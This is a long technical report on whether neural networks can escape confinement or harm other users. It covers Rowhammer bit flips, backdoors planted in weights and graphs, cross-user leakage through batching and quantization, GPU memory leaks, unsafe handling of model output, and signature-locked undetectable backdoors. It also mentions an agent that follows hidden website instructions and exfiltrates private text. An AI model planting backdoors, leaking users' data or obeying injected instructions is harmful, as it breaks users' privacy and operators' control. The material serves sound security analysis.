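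The known attacks all target cards with GDDR6 memory. HotHardware reported that cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory seemed safe. The GPUBreach paper, by Lin and colleagues, reports no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on large server GPUs, which use high-bandwidth memory. The absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety, because the number of bit flips that researchers could produce on one model of card grew about 7,000-fold between 2025 and 2026.

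### Why weights cannot easily hammer memory

In all five attacks, the attacker runs GPU code of their choosing. The code has to find neighbouring rows, reach them fast enough between refreshes and avoid the memory's defences. It also has to make every read go to the memory chips. Because GPUs normally keep recently used data in caches, the GPUHammer code used a special instruction to clear them.

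A person who supplies only weights cannot control the memory access pattern of a dense or convolutional layer, because the weights' values do not affect it. A rough calculation shows that this pattern also opens rows far too rarely to cause memory errors. Suppose a forward pass takes 1 millisecond and opens each row of weights ten times. In their GPUHammer work, Lin and colleagues measured 22 milliseconds between refreshes on the A6000. In that time the classifier would open each row 220 times, while the most sensitive memory in the list above needed about 4,800 openings.

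GPUThor suggests that a shortfall this large in access rate matters. Its code opened its target rows at about 6.6 times the rate of GPUHammer's and produced about 7,000 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The new pattern also avoided the memory's defences for longer, so the higher rate does not explain the whole increase, but the results suggest that flips quickly become rare as access slows.

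This reply is weaker for operations that turn values into addresses, such as embedding lookups, gathers and expert routing. A loop in the graph can also repeat a selection many times. Someone who controls the selecting values has some influence over which memory rows the GPU opens, especially if the table is too large for the caches. Someone who also chooses the graph's operations and their order has more influence.

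Caching and request merging would still be obstacles. If a model selects the same row repeatedly, the GPU normally reads it from a cache after the first time, and no standard ONNX operation clears a cache. GPUs also merge repeated requests from threads that run together. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues argue that this merging probably removed most of the extra intensity from GeForge's access pattern. Wan and colleagues wrote their own GPU code, so merging should be a greater problem for someone who controls only row numbers.

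These arguments make an attack through weights or inputs alone unlikely, but none of the five studies tested one. Their results show that the memory is vulnerable to a program that chooses its own access pattern, but not how close a model with many lookups could come to such a pattern. A direct test would be to run such models on one of the most vulnerable cards and count the bit flips. The case against an attack is much stronger for an ordinary image classifier with a fixed sequence of convolutions.

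### Bit flips that change the model

Another program on the machine can more easily use Rowhammer to alter the classifier than the reverse. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers, in which five bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of these five turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm every other number in the layer. In the GPUHammer experiments, a single such flip reduced the accuracy of each of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

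An attacker can also use bit flips to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. This is harder than ruining a model, because only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and their positions differ from chip to chip. In earlier methods, the attacker first chose which bits of the model to change and then had to find memory that would flip them. Extra flips elsewhere often spoiled the result.

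Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, first recorded which bits flipped in a particular DDR4 memory chip, then searched for a placement of the model's weights in which all those flips together produced a backdoor. In tests of two small image classifiers on three chips, pictures with the trigger received the attacker's chosen label close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%. The attacker needs no special privileges but must share the machine, know the model's weights and be able to influence where the operating system places them in memory. The flips occur only in the running copy, so checking the stored model file would not reveal them.

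In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues gained access to all of GPU memory and changed one branch instruction in NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library. The accuracy of classifiers that used the library fell from as much as 80% to zero, although their weights in memory were unchanged.

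## Can one user's data reach another user's result?

A busy server usually stacks the inputs of several users into one array, runs a single forward pass and sends each user the matching part of the output. This practice, called batching, keeps more of the GPU occupied. According to *Adaptive Request Scheduling for CodeLLM Serving with SLA Guarantees* (2025), batching is straightforward for ordinary image networks because pictures of a fixed size all need the same computation.

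The confinement claim allows a model to affect its host through its outputs, but the outputs of a batch go to different users. A model could therefore satisfy the claim and still reveal one user's data to another. Ruling this out requires non-interference, the property that one user's data cannot influence what another user receives.

### Two users in one array

Suppose user 1 sends (2, 1) to the two-label classifier worked through earlier, and user 2 sends (765, 0). The server makes each input one row of an array. Matrix multiplication then combines each row with the weights separately:

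- user 1: A scores 2 − 1 = 1, and B scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5
- user 2: A scores 765, and B scores 382.5 − 0.5 = 382

User 1 receives the label B, as before. No number from user 2's row appears in user 1's sums, so user 2 could send anything without changing those sums. ReLU, convolutions and softmax also treat each user's input separately. Batch normalisation does too, unless the model is still in training mode.

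The size of the batch can still affect the last digits of a result. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels divide up a sum differently depending on the size of the input, so extra requests can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. This reveals at most something about how many requests share the batch, not their contents. Serving programs have begun to adopt kernels that avoid the problem, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

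### One scale for the whole batch

Quantization saves time and memory by replacing precise numbers with coarser ones. A common version stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, along with a scale, which is the size of one step. Engineers can fix the scale in advance from typical data. With dynamic quantization, the runtime instead calculates it during each forward pass. The formula in ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear* is

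scale = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255

The operation takes the largest and smallest values from the entire array, which in a batch includes every user's row.

If user 1's input runs alone, the scale is 2 / 255, or about 0.008. The runtime stores 2 as 255 and 1 as 128, which stand for 2 and about 1.004. The scores hardly change, and the label is still B. When user 2's row joins the batch, the scale becomes 765 / 255 = 3. Dividing user 1's numbers by 3 and rounding gives 1 and 0, which stand for 3 and 0. A now scores 3 and B scores 1, so user 1 receives the label A because of a number in user 2's row.

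Pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph could not contain a value as extreme as 765. But runtimes also quantize the activations between layers, and the range of those activations depends on the picture.

The same effect lets an attacker learn about another user's input. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) put an attacker's input and another user's input in a batch of two and recorded the attacker's scores. They then paired the attacker's input with candidate images and looked for the one that produced scores closest to those recorded. Searching 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, they identified the exact image in all 20 trials on each of two deep networks and in 18 of 20 on a shallow network.

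The attack was much weaker when the candidates did not include the other user's image. The attacker then tried to infer only which digit the image showed, and was right 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Language models are easier targets because an attacker can list every possible token. On three small models, Foerster and colleagues recovered at least 99.6% of the tokens in the runs that finished within four hours.

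These tests took place under controlled conditions. When the researchers sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times with randomness supposedly turned off, the reported probabilities still varied. This noise could hide the small differences the attack relies on.

Giving each row its own scale removes the leak. In the example, user 1's scale would stay at 2 / 255 whatever user 2 sent. Many programs for serving language models already do this because it is more accurate. Foerster and colleagues found a shared scale as a default in ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and one mode of vLLM, and as an option in SGLang. vLLM's current documentation page, *Online Quantization*, still lists a shared scale for activations in that mode, but notes that some GPUs use a separate scale for each token in linear layers. vLLM also offers a mode with a scale for every 128 values within a row.

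### Multiplication that mixes rows

Even a matrix multiplication can mix users' data if its kernel uses a method such as Strassen's algorithm to reduce the number of multiplications. Applied twice, Strassen's algorithm needs 49 block multiplications instead of 64. It multiplies sums of blocks from each matrix, then adds and subtracts the products so that the unwanted terms cancel. Some of the block sums combine rows from different users.

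Rounding can let one user's data affect another user's result, even when exact arithmetic would cancel that data out. Suppose a kernel adds user 2's number to user 1's and later subtracts it, keeping only two significant digits. If user 1's number is 1 and user 2's is 10, (1 + 10) − 10 gives 1. If user 2's number is 1,000 instead, the sum of 1,001 rounds to 1,000 and the result is 0.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three such 8-bit methods on a language model with 14 billion parameters. They packed two requests into one forward pass and changed only the text of one. The answer to the other request changed for 39.6% to 51.8% of 164 questions. At least 99.4% of the time, the unchanged request's five most likely next tokens and their probabilities were also enough to identify which of 32 texts the other request contained. With two ordinary kernels that keep rows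 separate, no answer changed.

Accuracy tests would probably miss this, since fewer than 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Xie and colleagues also built a version without the leak. It converts each row to whole numbers separately, then mixes and cancels them without rounding. Its results match those of ordinary 8-bit integer multiplication bit for bit, and it still needs only 49 block multiplications.

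### Experts with limited room

Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens from a batch each expert, or sub-network, can accept. This spreads the work evenly, but one user's tokens can take space that another user's tokens would have used. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and a batch contains two tokens from user 1 followed by two from user 2, all best suited to that expert. User 1's tokens fill it, so the layer skips user 2's tokens or sends them to other experts.

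*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack in which one user's prompts change another user's answer. The researchers added a limit of 38 tokens per expert to Mixtral, an open language model, and ran batches of eight 12-token prompts. The attacker controlled seven prompts and searched for tokens that would fill the experts the eighth prompt needed. The model's most likely answer to "1+1=" changed from 2 to 1. Mixtral normally has no such limit and is not vulnerable. The attack also failed when each expert had room for half the tokens in the batch, or when the researchers shuffled the batch.

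Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that an attacker can use the competition to read another user's prompt. In the design they studied, each expert chooses the tokens it ranks highest. The attacker submits a guess at the other user's next token and arranges for the expert to have one place left. A correct guess ties with the real token, so their order in the batch decides which one gets the place. Swapping the order changes the attacker's output, which confirms the guess.

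The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 tokens, but under very favourable conditions. The attacker had a copy of the model and controlled the position of every input, including the other user's. The researchers used only the first two blocks of Mixtral, replaced its routing method, rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely, and limited the secret messages to common English words spelled out in letters. The result shows that this kind of routing can leak a prompt, but not that the attack would work on a commercial service.

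### Backdoors that copy between rows

Someone who controls the graph can add operations that copy data from one row to another, without relying on rounding or competition for space. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*. The added operations include a detector that looks for a secret trigger in the attacker's request and a switch that moves data between rows when the trigger is present. Depending on the design, the attacker receives another user's output or replaces it with one of their own. A backdoor in the weights alone normally changes only the answer to the request that contains the trigger.

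Because copying another user's answer does not reveal their question, Küchler and colleagues built a third version, which changes that user's intermediate values so that the model repeats the question in its answer. This version worked in at least 88% of tests on each of three language models when they chose the best layer.

The two backdoors copy and replace another user's output using standard ONNX operations for selecting and overwriting parts of an array. The graph needs no file or network access, and ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger. Together, the backdoors added 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file. But an attacker cannot normally choose a victim, because the server decides which requests share a batch.

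### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built the Batch Isolation Checker, which examines a graph before anyone deploys it. The checker follows where each user's data could go, without depending on a test input that happens to contain the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives every number in user 1's input the label 1, every number in user 2's input the label 2, and so on. Weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
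2. It passes the labels through every operation in the graph. ReLU keeps a number's label, for example, while addition combines the labels of the two numbers it adds.
3. Instead of a full list of labels, it keeps only the smallest and largest for each number.
4. At the end, it compares the labels on each output with the label of the user who will receive it. Any foreign label means that the graph may leak.

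Keeping two labels is enough because the checker only needs to know whether a number depends on one user or several. If the smallest and largest labels are equal, only one user's data could have influenced the number. If they differ, at least two users' data could have. The rule for combining two pairs is

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

Combining any pair with the neutral label (+∞, −∞) leaves that pair unchanged. Once a pair contains two different labels, no later combination can make them equal, so later operations in the graph cannot remove the evidence of an earlier mixture.

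In the two-row example, user 1's numbers start as (1, 1) and user 2's as (2, 2). Multiplying user 1's number by a weight gives (min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)), which is still (1, 1). Adding the products and the bias leaves the label at (1, 1). The shared scale, however, depends on both rows and therefore has the label (1, 2). Dividing by it passes that label to every number in the array:

| Stage | User 1's row, plain | User 2's row, plain | User 1's row, shared scale | User 2's row, shared scale |
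|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| After quantization | not used | not used | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Scores | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Verdict | Separate | Separate | May leak | May leak |

The checker would also flag a backdoor that copies rows. The backdoor's switch can select either user's data, so the result must carry both users' labels even if the trigger never appears.

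This method can raise false alarms. If a graph adds user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracts it exactly, the result depends only on user 1, but its label is still (1, 2). These false alarms are the tradeoff for soundness, meaning that everything the checker marks as safe is safe under its assumptions.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 ONNX model files from 519 repositories on Hugging Face. It proved 361 files free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269, all from dynamic quantization with a shared scale. The leaks appear to be unintentional. The checker reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050 files, which could happen if a file was invalid, if the software could not work out all its array sizes, if it did not use batches, or if it contained an operation the checker had no rule for.

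Of the files that received a verdict, 43% leaked, but this is a poor estimate for models in general because the researchers deliberately selected 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check, so an operator could reasonably check each model once before deployment.

### What the proof assumes

A proof applies only to the input sizes the checker used. A backdoor could stay inactive at one batch size or image size and activate at another, so an operator must check every combination the service will accept. The current checker cannot handle graphs whose array sizes depend on the data.

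The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly and that the server returns each row to the right user. The compiler assumption matters because a multiplication kernel can mix rows, as the ones Xie and colleagues tested do. Such a multiplication can look like any other in the graph, so the checker would wrongly treat its rows as separate. The server must also protect anything it stores between requests. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2025 attack that reconstructed earlier users' prompts by timing a cache shared between requests.

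The checker does not cover timing. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding one very long request to a batch increased the time another user waited for each token by 38.3%, and adding two increased it by 79.7%. A user could therefore detect that someone else had sent a long text, even if the graph kept each user's numbers separate. A classifier that resizes all pictures to one shape largely avoids this signal.

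### Data left behind in memory

Users who never share a batch can still share a GPU. Kernels keep the parts of a matrix they are working on in a small, fast region of the GPU called local memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw, found in 2023, in which some GPUs did not clear this region between programs. Any other program on the same machine with permission to run its own GPU code could then read the numbers left there. This breaks the confinement claim even if the graph passes every check, because the other program reads the model's numbers directly from local memory.

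On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the flaw exposed about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran, which added up to about 181 MB for each query to a language model with 7 billion parameters. That was enough to reconstruct most of the model's replies. The input to the last layer was about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory, so the researchers could copy it and repeat the final multiplication with publicly available weights. To simplify the demonstration, they had replaced the chat program's own multiplication routine with a more typical one.

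Trail of Bits found the flaw on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not vulnerable. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still appeared vulnerable. Qualcomm had a fix for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix to its customers.

AMD began releasing protections in May 2024. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, a new mode stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. Because the mode can slow the machine down, it is off by default and an administrator has to turn it on. A GPU with the latest driver may therefore still be exposed.

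Data can also remain in a GPU's global memory, which is much larger than its local memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a separate flaw that leaves data there. Prompts can also stay in the host's ordinary memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), researchers planted 16 marked pieces of text in requests to a language model that ran partly on a GPU. After three requests, a snapshot of the host's memory still contained all 16. Taking such a snapshot requires far more access than sending a request, but an intruder with that access could read earlier users' prompts as well as the current one. Clearing memory while the server ran greatly reduced the leftover text but did not remove all of it.

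## What can the outputs do once they leave the model?

A model's outputs reach the calling program even if the model satisfies the confinement claim and its server keeps users apart. Their effect there depends on how much information they carry and how the program uses them.

### How much an answer can carry

If a classifier has c labels and returns only the winning one, each answer carries at most log₂(c) bits, which is 1 bit for two labels and about 10 bits for 1,000. If the server returns all 1,000 scores as 32-bit numbers, each answer can hold up to 32,000 bits. At ten calls per second, sending one megabyte (8 million bits) from the 1,000-label classifier would take about 22 hours if it returns only labels (about 803,000 calls), or 25 seconds if it returns all the scores (250 calls).

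In practice, a classifier's outputs carry less data than their size in bits allows. Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which rules out most combinations of 32-bit numbers. A model that used every output to send data would also be useless as a classifier.

If the classifier uses no random-number generator, its output depends only on the input and the weights, so it can reveal information only about those two. The sender already knows the input, but the weights may contain secrets because training can store parts of the training data in them.

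### Training data in the answers

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, built a face classifier that revealed its training pictures one bit at a time. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier on private pictures using code from an attacker. The code runs in a sealed environment, so the attacker never sees the pictures. Later the attacker can query the finished model like any other customer, and receives only labels. The attack has four steps:

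1. During training, the code converts some of the private pictures into a string of bits.
2. It generates artificial inputs by a fixed recipe, for example pictures that are black except for one pixel. It gives each a label that stands for the next bits of the string.
3. It trains the network on the real and artificial examples together, using an ordinary training algorithm.
4. The attacker later generates the same artificial inputs, sends them to the model and reads the bits from the labels.

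Song and his co-authors tested this on a network that classified faces as male or female. Each stored picture had 50 × 50 grey pixels at 4 bits per pixel, so recovering one took 10,000 queries. With 170,000 artificial inputs, they recovered 17 faces. The pixels were off by an average of 11.4 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the faces were still recognisable. The network's accuracy on new pictures fell by only half a percentage point, to 96.94%.

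Extra labels helped less than the formula suggests. A network that recognised 530 people could in theory reveal 9 bits per query, but training failed when the researchers tried to encode more than 4. At 4 bits per query they recovered 44 pictures, but accuracy fell by 3.72 points, which the company might notice. The company might also notice 170,000 artificial examples in the training set alongside 57,000 real ones, although adding altered copies of pictures is common.

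The attack is consistent with the confinement claim, because all the data leaves through permitted answers. It also fits the argument from training, because the loss still depended only on the outputs. The attacker had added training examples whose "correct" output was a secret.

An attacker who obtains the weights can take far more than one who sees only the outputs. Song and colleagues hid 70% of one text classifier's training documents in the lowest bits of its weights.

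Later attacks recover whole examples more directly. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network with a hidden second task of reconstructing training images when a query contains a trigger. A data owner could use the same method by planting a trigger in their own data and later testing whether someone else's model was trained on that data.

Networks can also memorise data without an attacker's help. *Transpose Attack* (2023) notes that complete examples memorised by accident are generally harder to extract from large networks than from very small ones. But *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that accidental memorisation remains a concern even when developers avoid overtraining. Language models can also repeat long passages they have memorised. *Retracing the Past* (2025) counts a passage as memorised word for word if at least 50 consecutive tokens match the training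 text. It cites earlier work in which unusual prompts occasionally made models produce such passages.

Blocking memorised text can itself reveal training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) examines a filter that stops a language model from producing any 20-token sequence found in its training data. If the filter blocks a sequence, an attacker learns that it was in the data. To simulate a model trained on 1,000 secret cryptographic keys, the researchers added the keys only to the filter. Their attack recovered about 90% of the keys using around 340,000 queries. The leak came entirely from the filter, which is software outside the model.

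### What the calling program does with an answer

The same output can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another:

| Use of the output | Example | What the output determines |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in a fixed table | Label 207 puts a photograph in the album "Dogs" | Which of the developer's entries applies |
| Comparison with a threshold | A spam score above 0.9 blocks a message | Which of two actions follows |
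| Part of a file path, web page or database query | The program saves a photograph in a folder named after its label | Some of the text in a command |
| Execution | The program runs code that a language model wrote | The whole command |

With a fixed lookup table and a correct bounds check, an output can cause only actions that the developer listed. If one of those actions is unlocking a door, a wrong answer can still let a stranger in, whether the error is accidental or caused by a planted trigger. A threshold limits the output to two actions, but the developer has to decide what happens to a score of NaN. The spam filter in the table would let the message through, because NaN is not above 0.9.

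Building a file path from a label name is riskier if the model's maker wrote the name. Suppose the program reads the label names from a file supplied with the weights. A name containing "..", which means the parent folder, could make the program save the photograph outside its intended folder, even though the network only chose a label number. If the developer writes the list of names instead, the maker can't insert text into the path.

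A language model returns free text, so a fixed table is rarely enough. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, defines one such risk, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, as insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before other software receives it. OWASP's examples include passing the output to an operating system command line and showing it on a web page, where a browser may run any script it contains. In another example, a user asks a chatbot to write a database query that deletes every table, and the program runs the query without checking it.

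Users can influence a model's output through their prompts, so a program that acts on that output gives them indirect access to everything it does with it. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that solves mathematical problems by running code that a language model writes for each one. A user could word a "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt the site's database. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts this with older attacks on websites, in which the attacker has to supply the harmful code directly.

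### Model output that a server ran as code

A flaw in vLLM, a server program for language models, shows how this can happen by mistake. Some language models can request a tool, such as a calculator or a file search, by writing its name and arguments in a set format. A parser in the server finds this text and converts each argument into a number, a list or another type of value.

vLLM's parser for the model Qwen3-Coder handled unfamiliar types with Python's `eval` function, which runs a piece of text as a Python expression. If the text is "[1, 2]", the result is a list of two numbers. If the text calls a function that deletes files, Python deletes them. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any logged-in user who could get the model to put code in a tool argument could run that code on the server.

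The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, could be exploited only if the operator had turned on tool requests and selected this parser, and the argument's type was undefined or unknown to the parser. vLLM's developers introduced the flaw in version 0.10.0 and fixed it in 0.10.1.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and explains that it wasn't put in the most serious category because exploiting it required a login.

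The server ran the code after the model had returned its output, so the flaw is consistent with all the premises about the forward pass. A classifier that returned only a label number could not have triggered it, because `eval` would have received only a number.

Searching an output for a tool request can also stall the server, even if the server never executes the text. NVD's *CVE-2025-48887* describes another vLLM parser whose search pattern was so complicated that certain text could do this. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's output tokens can be enough to compromise its inference engine, the software that runs the model.

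Such flaws make up a small share of those reported. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects for language models. They traced 24 (4.5%) to unchecked model output:

- 11 let an attacker run code or commands
- five let an attacker change a database query
- four let an attacker manipulate files
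- three put scripts into web pages
- one made the server send requests for the attacker

Unsafe loading of model files caused slightly more (28), and 431 were ordinary software flaws such as poor access control. The count covers only published flaws in popular open-source projects, so it does not measure how often companies make the same mistake in their private software.

### When outputs change later inputs

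A model's outputs can affect its later inputs even if the calling program handles the outputs safely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan. The prediction determines the interest rate, which changes the customer's finances and therefore the chance of repayment. Researchers call this performative prediction.

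A prediction can also change people's behavior in ways that make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that traffic forecasts can negate themselves, for example when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted jam. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also counts deliberate attempts to change a model's answer among these effects. When spammers reword their messages to pass a filter, the filter's earlier decisions change its later inputs.

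The weights stay fixed throughout, but many organisations later retrain their models on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses what happens when they do this repeatedly. If D(w) is the data that appears after an organisation deploys weights w, each round of retraining chooses

w_new = the w that minimises the average of ℓ(z; w) over examples z from D(w_old)

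A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it has influenced gives the same model again.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the same chance of default, p, for a group of similar borrowers. Higher predictions lead to higher interest rates, which cause more defaults, so the actual default rate is 0.10 + 0.5p. The bank starts with p = 0.10, and 15% of the borrowers default. It retrains the model to predict 0.15, and 17.5% default. Further rounds bring the prediction and the default rate towards 0.20, where the prediction is accurate and retraining changes nothing. If the coefficient on p were above 1 instead of 0.5, each round would move the prediction further from any stable value.

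At the stable point, 20% of borrowers default, but only 10% would have done so if the bank had predicted no defaults. The prediction looks good because it matches the outcome it helped cause, but it doesn't distinguish the borrowers who will default from those who won't. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that it is always possible to find predictions that influence outcomes and still match them on average, but that these predictions may explain none of the differences between outcomes.

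A stable model may not have the lowest loss. In the example, the average squared error is 0.16 at the stable point. Predicting 0 for everyone would reduce it to 0.10, because the lower interest rate would prevent defaults and make the borrowers easier to predict. A training method that accounted for the borrowers' reactions would therefore favour predictions that steer them.

A company that tries several models on real customers and keeps the one with the best results is selecting for influence, much as the evolutionary searches described earlier selected for physical effects. Ordinary retraining doesn't do this, since each round treats the data as given. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a company with enough "performative power" can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it.

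### From a single answer to an agent

A language model is a classifier whose labels are tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each choice carries up to 17 bits, and a reply of 500 tokens can hold about 1 KB, enough for a short program. The model becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and gives it tools:

1. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, all as text.
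2. The software runs the model repeatedly, adding one token to the text each time.
3. When the text contains a complete tool request, a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments.
4. The software runs the tool, which might read a file, send a message or execute a program.
5. The software adds the tool's result to the text and returns to the second step, until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit.

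The network performs the same kind of calculation in the loop as it would in a single call, but its outputs can have much larger effects:

| | One classifier call | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | One | Often thousands |
| Output | A label from a fixed list | Text with almost any content |
| Source of the next input | The user | Earlier outputs and the results of tools |
| Memory between passes | None in the network | The growing text and any files the tools write |
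| Possible effects on the host | The actions the developer attached to the labels | Anything the tools and their permissions allow |

The difference in how much harm a classifier and a language model can cause comes from the surrounding software. A program could call a two-label classifier eight times, join the answers into one byte, and repeat this until it had a file to execute. The classifier could then cause as much harm as a language model with the same permissions, although few developers would have a reason to build such a program.

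The confinement claim can be true of every forward pass of an agent while the host has very little protection. When an agent deletes a file, the network only calculates probabilities, and a tool makes the system call. This is consistent with the claim because the effect passes through the network's outputs. The agent as a whole also fails Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no information between calls, since it can write a note to a file and read it later.

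Tools also let third parties supply inputs, so an attack can happen even when the user and the model's maker are both honest. In one example from OWASP's guidance, a user asks a tool to summarise a website that contains hidden instructions to the language model. The model follows them, collects private text from the conversation and sends it to the attacker's server.

The argument from training is also less reassuring here. If developers train an agent by rewarding completed tasks, the reward depends on what the tools do to files and other programs. Training then favours effects on the host that help complete the task, including some that the developers didn't intend.

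Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that improper output handling fell to tenth place in OWASP's 2026 list, while "excessive agency" rose to third because applications now give models more tools. Excessive agency lets unexpected or manipulated outputs lead to damaging actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists the main causes of excessive agency as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

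The rankings combine expert opinion with incident records, and the two can disagree. Prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, ranks first but would not reach the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks become public. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in an OWASP (2026) announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

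## Can testing or reading the weights rule out hidden behaviour?

A user who downloads a model as a safetensors file can read every weight in it and, with a trusted graph and runtime, calculate the model's answer to any particular picture. But reading the weights doesn't reveal how the model will answer for pictures that nobody has tried. If the maker has planted a hidden behaviour for those pictures, it doesn't violate the confinement claim because it changes only the returned answer, though that answer may still unlock a door or approve a loan.

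Nobody can test a classifier on every possible image, even when the images are very small. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible 28 × 28 images with 256 grey levels, a common format for handwritten digits. A computer that tested a billion images per second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹⁶ of them.

### What a million tests show

If a classifier fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n randomly drawn tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million tests, this chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.000003, so a million passes show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests.

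This limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A tester who runs a million X-rays from one hospital learns little about how the classifier handles images from another hospital's scanner, and nothing about how it handles an input that someone has chosen on purpose. Suppose a digit classifier gives a wrong answer whenever 20 particular pixels have 20 particular grey levels. A random image has those values with probability 256⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸. The tester's limit is correct for random images, but an attacker who knows the 20 pixels and their values can cause an error at will.

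### Backdoors that leave traces

A planted behaviour of this kind is a backdoor, and the 20 grey levels are its trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration in neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They added pictures with a small mark and a false label to the training data, and the network learned to associate the mark with the label. One of their classifiers identified American road signs correctly but classified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs.

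Such a backdoor leaves evidence in the model. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe how the detector Neural Cleanse looks for this evidence. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that would make the network give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the detector flags the model. It can miss triggers spread over the whole picture, such as a slight warping. Later detectors also search the network's intermediate values, and later attacks suppress the evidence those detectors use.

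### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker can plant a backdoor that defenders cannot detect, or whether each side will keep finding ways to beat the other. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company secretly keeps a key, which it can use to work out how an applicant could get approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It can then charge applicants for this information.

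"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier and produces a key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input that gets a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. Efficient means that the program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for an auditor who can only send inputs and see answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for one who has all the weights.

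A simple black-box backdoor adds a checksum to the network. The attacker divides the input numbers into n groups and picks n secret bits. The checksum tests whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative entries. If all n results match the secret bits, the network gives the attacker's answer instead of its normal one. An arbitrary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 2,048 is less than 10⁻⁶¹⁶. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But the secret bits are stored in the network, so anyone who reads it can use the backdoor too.

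A digital signature removes that weakness. Signature schemes use a private key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures, and the public key is of no practical help in forging one. The backdoored classifier contains only the public key. It treats its input as three parts, a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature s:

- if s is a valid signature of (w, y), it returns y
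- otherwise, it returns the original classifier's answer

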